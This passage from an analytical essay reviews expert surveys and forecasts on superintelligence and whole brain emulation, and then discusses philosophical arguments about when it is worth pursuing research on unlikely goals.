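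Ten years earlier, the same institute had asked for more research and avoided the word "superintelligence". Its 2025 lists of notable signatories do not include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, who had all signed the one-sentence statement about extinction risk. Agreeing that a risk is a global priority does not commit them to supporting a ban on what their companies are trying to build. The lists do include non-scientists such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, so the number of signatories is not a measure of scientific opinion.

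Russell denied that the proposed prohibition was a ban "in the usual sense". In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures from developers who say their technology could cause extinction. But its wording makes a lasting ban likely, because AI researchers have never reached broad consensus on anything about superintelligence.

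### Warnings from inside the companies

Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI, but by September 2026 they were coming from within the leading AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". X counted more than 110 million views of the post, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

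Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then backed him publicly while keeping his own job. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting as a graduate student, joined OpenAI's board the same week. He wrote that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment methods.

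Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability with no calculation behind it. Axios points out that inside a laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Hinton has estimated 10 to 20 per cent, and the difference between the two estimates probably means very little. Precision hardly matters here, because 10 per cent is a million times the risk per flight that Price took as his limit. If Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the danger would still be a thousand times that limit.

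Hinton remained fairly cautious about timing. In June, he said in Fortune (2026) that AI would match Albert Einstein at some point in the next 20 years, though perhaps not in the next few. By then he was also blaming the economic system for much of the harm he expected. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Few people in June would have expected that in 2026, though it is not an achievement on the scale of general relativity.

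Alpöge's announcement seems to have prompted a warning from Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of machines a thousand times more capable than themselves, Common Dreams reports. He urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down.

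Several scientists still disagree, for different reasons. Melanie Mitchell, whose doubts about narrow progress date from before ChatGPT, told CBS News for *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of people. She said this in September, before the autumn's mathematical results, but those results concern one kind of ability and she was talking about the whole range. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who like Hawking is not an AI researcher, went further in November and said there was no risk that superintelligence was coming. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology.

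### What changed their minds

If the scientists' own accounts are right, their attitudes changed mainly because machines gained new capabilities. Each saw a machine do something he had thought was especially hard, which was perception for Selman, fluent language for Hofstadter, and reasoning for Bengio. Responding to such evidence is sensible, but the evidence is ambiguous. Someone who believes that only a true intelligence could write poetry, and then sees a machine write some, can conclude either that the machine is intelligent or that poetry was a poor test.

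The arguments were mostly old. The AAAI panel had already considered Good's intelligence explosion and remained sceptical. Bengio's case comes closest to an experiment, because he considered Russell's argument twice. In 2019 he understood it but carried on as before. In 2023, after seeing GPT-4, he changed the direction of his career in response to much the same argument. Hinton's point about digital machines was newer to him and Bengio, but it too became urgent only once the machines had abilities worth copying.

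Researchers also found it easier to speak publicly about the risks. In the interview that WNYC Studios broadcast, Hinton said he had left Google to "blow the whistle". The 2023 statement made it easier for others to speak, and by 2026 Hubinger could predict a one-in-ten chance of extinction while working at a company preparing to go public. This greater freedom helps explain when people spoke, and Hofstadter's case shows that a researcher can be privately alarmed for years before the public hears of it. But it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, since both say their beliefs had only just changed.

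The scientists who changed their minds also listened to each other. Bengio cites Hinton's talk, and Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton compared AI to the invention of the wheel. Their three changes of mind within six months are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. Scientists who change their minds also get attention out of proportion to their number, because newspapers rarely report that a computer scientist's views have stayed the same.

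## What surveys of experts show

Surveys can reach scientists whose opinions never make the news, including neuroscientists who have never spoken publicly about uploading. The common weakness of these surveys is that most people invited don't reply.

### Neuroscientists on emulation

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is the most useful survey on uploading, though it is mainly about memory. It surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Invitations went to 273 researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, of whom 33 replied (12.1 per cent), and to 3,830 people with work listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, of whom 279 replied (7.3 per cent). The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it gave enthusiasts for uploading no particular reason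 to take part. However, more than nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply, and their views are unknown.

Of the respondents, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than of molecular details. They disagreed about what a scan would have to include, though a majority thought that researchers could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules but would need to see structures about 500 nanometres across. Miller and Hayworth's foundation disagree mostly about details between those two sizes.

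The three authors then described an ideal aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation of a laboratory animal's brain and asked what researchers could do with the result.

| What researchers would have | What they might achieve in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| The preserved brain | Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| A structural map of the brain, and recordings of brain activity from other animals of the species | An emulation that accurately reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
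| A structural map, and recordings from the same animal's brain cells | The same emulation | 62% |

Few of the neuroscientists gave an answer near the median of 41 per cent in the top row. Their answers clustered around 10 per cent, from people who think the memories are probably lost, and around 75 per cent, from people who think they are probably still there. A statistical test supported this split.

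The first two medians are also oddly close. Reproducing all of an animal's remembered behaviour takes far more information than decoding one memory, so it ought to be less likely. Some respondents may have been reassured by the recordings from other animals, which were available only in the emulation question. Others may have been guessing. Some who agreed that synapses store memories added that this was "wild speculation".

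Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of three species. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The figure of 2125 is approximate. Respondents chose from a list of years that rose in steps of ten to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Anyone whose best guess was between about 2110 and 2137 had to round it to 2125.

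The dates also fit poorly with the probabilities. The median respondent was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200, but gave only a 62 per cent chance that an emulation built from a complete map and recordings of the same animal could work, even in theory. Respondents who expected future scientists to find a better method could believe both, but it is more likely that many didn't check one answer against the other.

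This survey gives some support to the Allen Institute's claim that scientists now expect human emulation eventually. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents put the chance of it ever happening below 10 per cent. But the institute's estimate of a few decades is much earlier than 2125.

Researchers who specialise in memory were more pessimistic about decoding it, with a median estimate of 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the conference group. There were so few specialists that this difference could be due to chance.

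All three authors have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people, McKenzie works for the non-profit Sparks Brain Preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. These interests may have influenced which questions they asked. They told respondents to assume ideal preservation, which nobody has demonstrated in a human brain. They defined an emulation by its structure and behaviour, and did not ask whether it would be conscious or the same person.

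### Doctors and brain preservers

The same three researchers later surveyed 334 American doctors through an online platform for healthcare workers. Zeleznikow-Johnston summarised the results in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, an article in his newsletter, Preserving Hope. The doctors considered an elderly patient who wants preservation, has a cardiac arrest and is preserved within minutes. Scans and biopsies show that the brain is intact down to its synapses. The median doctor gave this patient a 25 per cent chance of eventual revival.

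When the question used words instead of numbers, 27.9 per cent of the doctors found some form of revival somewhat or very plausible, and 47 per cent found it somewhat or very implausible. This is consistent with the numerical answers, because a doctor who gives something a one-in-four chance may well call it implausible.

The question allowed revival by any method, so the 25 per cent is not an estimate for uploading. Doctors also have no special knowledge of emulation, but they know more about caring for the dying. The researchers asked them about a terminally ill patient who has chosen an assisted death, wants preservation and has lost consciousness after taking the medication. Asked whether it should be legal to begin preservation while the patient's heart is still beating, 44.3 per cent said it probably or definitely should, and 28.8 per cent said it probably or definitely shouldn't. Nectome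 lost its partnership with MIT in 2018 over a similar plan.

Zeleznikow-Johnston says he was hoping for results like these. He accepts that optimistic doctors may have been more likely to answer. He has published the questions and raw data and invited sceptics to repeat the survey.

The highest estimate comes from people involved in biostasis, which covers both cryonics and chemical preservation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 22 of the 46 people invited. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that whole brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier.

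The wording helps explain the high number, because "ever" sets no deadline and a single successful revival would count. Selection also matters, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because people who think preservation is hopeless rarely make it their career. The practitioners' views on the biology were less unusual. When given the same statement about memory and synapses as the neuroscientists, 81 per cent of the practitioners agreed, compared with 70.5 per cent of the neuroscientists.

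The practitioners differed more clearly from philosophers on whether a person would survive emulation. Among the practitioners, 73 per cent at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival, whereas philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey favoured "death" over "survival" by two to one.

### Which digital mind would come first?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50 per cent chance that one would exist by 2050.

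Participants thought brain simulations, including whole brain emulations, were the most promising candidates for digital minds in principle. The median participant gave them an 88 per cent chance of being able to support experience, against 70 per cent for machine-learning systems such as language models. But participants gave brain simulations only a 15 per cent chance of being the first digital minds, compared with 50 per cent for machine-learning systems. One participant cited the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals as a reason to doubt that emulations would come soon.

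Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and organisations working on AI safety and policy. They warn that they probably over-represented people who consider the subject important. Somebody who agrees with Anil Seth that computation is not enough for consciousness is less likely to join a research group on digital minds. The comparison between brain simulations and machine learning is more informative than the 90 per cent figure, because general enthusiasm for digital minds would raise the estimates for both.

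### Early polls about intelligent machines

AI researchers have been answering questions like these for half a century. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". In 2006 the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than 50 years.

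Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report both polls along with their own, from 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier standard than the one in later surveys. They asked respondents by what year they would see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that such a machine existed, and how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point.

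They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied, or 31 per cent.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it | Mean chance of an existential catastrophe if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
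| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |

The people most committed to building general AI were the most likely to reply. They supplied 42 per cent of the answers and raised the overall median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years to 75 per cent. The most-cited authors' figure of 50 per cent is a better guide to mainstream opinion in the field at the time, but it comes from only 29 people.

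Averages can also mislead when a few answers are extreme. For all respondents together, the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean, with no equally early ones to offset them. If five experts say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2500, their median is 2040 and their mean is 2131, which is at least 80 years from every answer. Both survey figures exclude the 4 per cent who answered "never".

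The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He wrote that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also stayed away, so they pressed 28 non-respondents to reply. Three did, which was too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

Their poll also shows that mainstream AI researchers saw little connection between mind uploading and superintelligence. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 46 per cent of the attendees at the general AI conferences included whole brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did.

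Expected dates did not steadily get earlier in the following years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which first-time participants gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in a 2016 survey. But the combined forecast of people who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076.

### 2047 or 2116

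The largest of these surveys took place in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. They published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to assume that science continued without major disruption, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier, a smaller survey with the same question had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

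Other respondents estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2116.

The date given for automating every occupation is 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. This is puzzling because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. Before answering, respondents asked about occupations had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that would be automated. Perhaps automation seems harder when people think about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, than when they think about "every task".

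A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. The survey asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 per cent, that machines could do every task. It asked others how probable this was within a given number of years. Answers to the first question implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of about 2040 and about 2057.

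Getting a single date from the answers also takes some processing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The 2047 date is therefore not reliable enough to plan around, but the survey is still good evidence that opinion had shifted, because the forecast moved 13 years closer in a single year under the same method.

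Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. Multiplying that 60 per cent by the 50 per cent chance that machines can do every task by 2047 implies at least a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2077. This is a rough calculation, since the two figures come from different sets of answers.

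Respondents also judged a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

They share some views on risk with each camp. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). About 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, yet 55 per cent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Stuart Russell has warned that an advanced system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A majority called this problem very important or among the most important in the field.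 But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, which is a milder form of Andrew Ng's position.

### The argument over 5 per cent

When a preprint appeared in January 2024, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from people the organisers had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully, since nobody had asked them to support their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part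 and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not say how it would happen.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey had attracted junior people who get less email, and noted that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics objected that part of the funding came from Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity.

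AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers such criticisms in a methods *FAQ* by Katja Grace. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when extinction came up. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median estimate, 5 per cent, as everyone else.

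Grace also found that some groups were less likely to reply. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the usual rate, and they expected advanced machines sooner and gave higher probabilities of disaster. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the results more alarming. She says that funding for such work is easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

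This is a good answer to the charge of self-selection. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is also fairly weak, because AI Impacts asked separately about extinction or a similar loss of human power without telling people to assume anything, and the medians were 5 or 10 per cent. His complaint about analysis is harder to answer, because if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same 5 per cent as everyone else, the figure probably doesn't come from careful thought.

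People may also choose 5 per cent when they mean only "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked the question, and were much lower when researchers first gave the odds of rare events as examples. In the same project, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.38 per cent.

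Grace says people often used to claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and she argues that the survey disproves this. She doesn't claim that the numbers are reliable. She is right on this narrower point, and it doesn't matter much whether the typical researcher's 5 per cent should have been 1 per cent.

### Forecasts that come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047, but forecasters can build a track record on questions that are settled sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

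Experts have so far tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions they made in late 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader cautioned that the set contained only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers.

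In a more striking example, from mathematics, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. Anyone who had thought this might well happen within a year would have put the chance by 2040 much higher, though a 60 per cent forecast that comes true is not exactly a mistake.

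Experts have also erred in the other direction. Between 2016 and 2023, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and her colleagues pushed back their forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in both surveys.

Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement among them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

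The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, by mid-2026, the median expert on the panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. The question did not define AGI; panellists instead predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that it existed. This avoids a long argument about definitions, but panellists also have to forecast how their colleagues will use the term, as well as what machines will do.

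Forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 users of a public forecasting site gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' date. The site's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, which are lagging, but doesn't require original scientific insight.

LEAP's wording has also been criticised. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that even the slowest of three scenarios for 2030 described something close to AGI, so panellists could not choose a future with less progress. The Institute describes the same scenario as one in which AI is merely a capable assistant. Readers also objected to how the Institute had presented the answers, because the question had asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would say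 in 2030. The Institute revised its report, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

In May and June 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, the panel estimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' estimates at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given machine would be can therefore give very different overall risks if they disagree about when it will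 exist.

### The two proposals side by side

In the largest surveys, AI researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, and neuroscientists expected the first human emulation around 2125. It is hard to believe both dates, because such machines would also be better at neuroscience, and Bostrom long ago listed uploading among the technologies a superintelligence could quickly develop. Anyone who accepts the AI researchers' date should probably expect emulation well before 2125, if it is possible at all. The neuroscientists may have doubted that such machines were coming, or may not have considered them.

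| | Uploading | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues: 312 neuroscientists, 2024 | Grace and colleagues: 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 |
| Response rate | 12.1% of memory specialists and 7.3% of conference participants | 15% |
| 10% chance | Human emulation by 2075 | Machines better at every task by 2027 |
| 50% chance | Human emulation by 2125 | Machines better at every task by 2047, or at every occupation by 2116 |
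| The further step | 40% that an emulation with an animal's memories could in theory come from its preserved brain | 60% that machines would be vastly better than people within 30 years of matching them at every task |
| More committed groups | Biostasis practitioners: 62% on average that emulation could ever revive somebody already preserved | General AI conference attendees in 2012: 90% for superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence |
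| Interests behind the survey | Two authors work for organisations that preserve people or brains | Funders concerned about existential risk from AI |
| Left out of the main survey | Whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person | A direct date for superintelligence |
| Record of the forecasts | None has come due | Mixed, with recent progress often faster than experts expected |

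## Reasons to study a proposal one thinks unlikely

Somebody who agrees with the median neuroscientist that human emulation has a 10 per cent chance of being achieved by 2075 may still want a few people to work on it. Whether that makes sense is a question of pursuit-worthiness.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, for example by making it more precise, applying it to new problems or testing it. Scientists often do one without the other. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) mentions the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists still explore although they know it grossly distorts real magnets.

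According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan also proposed that a research tradition is rational to pursue if it is getting better at solving problems faster than its rivals are. She criticised this rule, with the young field of cognitive science in mind. By this rule, AI is clearly worth pursuing today. Uploading is harder to judge, because brain mapping has become far cheaper but researchers still have not emulated the worm after forty years.

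The rule also ignores the resources needed to test a hypothesis. Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh those resources against the benefits, an idea they take from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who complained that hypotheses come in overwhelming numbers and each takes time, energy and money to test. The safest projects will teach researchers something whatever happens. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they could argue that the Large Hadron Collider would be informative even if it ruled the particle out. A thorough attempt to emulate a worm has some of the same appeal, since researchers would learn something even if it failed.

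### Spreading the bets

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argues that a scientific community can benefit when some of its members work on a theory that is probably false, even though an individual scientist who wants to believe true things seems to have little reason to do so. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if du Toit's choice was irrational given the evidence at the time.

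A story about chemists illustrates why an approach that seems unlikely to work can still be worth studying. The chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule, and they can either use X-rays or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and they are still working on the problem.

Kitcher then calculates how the chemists should have divided themselves. Suppose that n people working on a method give it a chance of success of

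p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new person adds less than the last. If there are N chemists and only one of the two methods can work, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Take 100 chemists and set k at 0.05. The best division then depends on how much more promising X-rays are than toy models:

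| Ratio of the two methods' prospects | Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 73 | 27 |
| 100 to 1 | 96 | 4 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100 | 0 |

If the prospects of success are 60 per cent for X-rays and 6 per cent for the other method, putting everybody on X-rays gives the community a 59.6 per cent chance of success. Moving 27 people to the other method raises it to 62.9 per cent, because a seventy-fourth X-ray chemist would have added almost nothing.

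Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. On the curve he uses, if a method needs 50 people to reach its full potential, five people get it less than 3 per cent of the way there. A token effort can therefore be a waste even when a serious one would be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether the few hundred people working on brain emulation are enough to reach critical mass.

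But the chemists in Kitcher's example all want the same thing, so his argument explains why an unlikely method can deserve researchers, not why an unlikely goal can. Scientists who could study emulation could also study malaria, and work on emulation wouldn't help a community that cares about malaria if its malaria research failed. People usually defend unlikely goals with one of the four arguments below.

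### High stakes at modest odds

Huw Price argued against *Nature*'s editors that a grave enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. This argument justifies research as well only if work done beforehand would improve the outcome.

Physicists disagreed about whether to take the atomic bomb seriously when it seemed unlikely. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published on If Anyone Builds It, a website that campaigns against building superintelligence, recounts the exchange. Leo Szilard told Isidor Rabi that he was worried about nuclear chain reactions, and Rabi passed this on to Enrico Fermi. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

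The problem with this reasoning is that it seems to work at any probability if the stakes are high enough. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. His victim, Pascal, chooses by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. So the mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents.

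A mugger asks Pascal for his 10 livres and promises him 100 in return. Pascal puts the chance of payment at one in 1,000, which makes the offer worth a tenth of a livre, so he refuses. If the mugger promised 20,000 livres, Pascal ought to accept at any chance better than one in 2,000. Pascal says he would trust that promise much less, but he also admits that he sets no upper limit on the value of happy days of life. The mugger can therefore promise more and more of them until the offer's expected value exceeds 10 livres, despite Pascal's doubts.

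*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* brings the story closer to real arguments about research. A stranger in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible facts about how many people might live in the future and a minute chance that an everyday act will affect them, without appealing to magic. Grant applications about the long-term future often use a similar argument.

In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) replies to Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging" by building on Pascal's remark that bigger promises are less believable. If doubling the promise always at least halves the chance of delivery, a bigger promise never makes the offer better. This argument works well against strangers who want money, but less well against warnings of extinction, because the eight billion people who could die already exist and nobody has to take their number on trust. Claims about trillions of future people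 are closer to the mugger's promises.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page for the effective altruism movement, offers another reply. People vote in elections although one vote has only a tiny chance of deciding the result, and nobody calls this a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison is fair with regard to the size of the probability. But past elections give some idea of how often the result is close, whereas we have no record for estimating how often a research paper prevents a catastrophe.

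The expert surveys' estimates, such as 10 per cent for emulation and 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome from AI, are far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Those tiny probabilities enter the argument with the claim that a particular piece of work would change the outcome. An advocate who carefully estimates the danger but not the usefulness of the research therefore omits the part of the argument most vulnerable to Bostrom's objection.

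### Useful by-products

Scientists can justify work on emulation by its by-products, without estimating how likely the main goal is to succeed. Emulation needs better microscopes, tracing software and brain maps, and biologists who study disease can use all of these even if nobody is ever uploaded.

A by-product counts in favour of an ambitious goal only if direct funding would not have produced it. People who want microscopes can fund them directly. Likewise, the Human Brain Project's atlases should be compared with what the same money would have produced if it had gone to people whose aim was to make atlases.

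Trying to emulate a whole brain would sometimes produce knowledge that narrower research would not. A laboratory that studies how flies court needs to understand only a few circuits, so it is unlikely to pay for data on every neuron, its chemistry and its activity in the same animal. Emulating the whole fly requires all of that data, and an emulation that goes wrong could expose gaps that no single laboratory was looking for. This is a decent reason to try emulating a worm or a fly, but a poor reason to try emulating a person, because the extra expense is vast and most of the useful tools would already exist.

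Research on controlling a superintelligence has useful by-products too. The sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 thought that methods for verifying complex systems would be valuable whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. The objection that such work would be done anyway has more force here, since companies need their current products to follow instructions and will pay for much of it. They have less reason to pay for methods useful only for machines nobody has built.

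### Rutherford's moonshine

People who defend unpopular ideas often cite experts who dismissed something that later happened. A common example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. *The Times* reported on 12 September 1933 that he had told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993), Szilard took this as a personal challenge. Nine years later, Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor in Chicago.

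*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. Making the beam took far more energy than the reactions released, and the post compares the idea to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN. Rutherford was right about protons, but he was wrong to extend his verdict to everyone who hoped for power from atoms. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge and can enter a nucleus much more easily than protons can.

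Rutherford may not have believed his famously wrong forecast about nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release this energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapons that could follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also attributes this fear to him.

Rutherford kept splitting atoms, too. In the same speech he called the subject scientifically interesting because it gave insight into the atom. In Laudan's terms, he rejected the claim about power but pursued the research.

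The general objection to such stories is that people remember the dismissed proposals that later succeeded. If experts dismiss 1,000 proposals and five later succeed, a book about those five would make the experts look foolish, although they were right 99.5 per cent of the time. To learn anything from Rutherford, we also need cases in which experts were right to dismiss a proposal.

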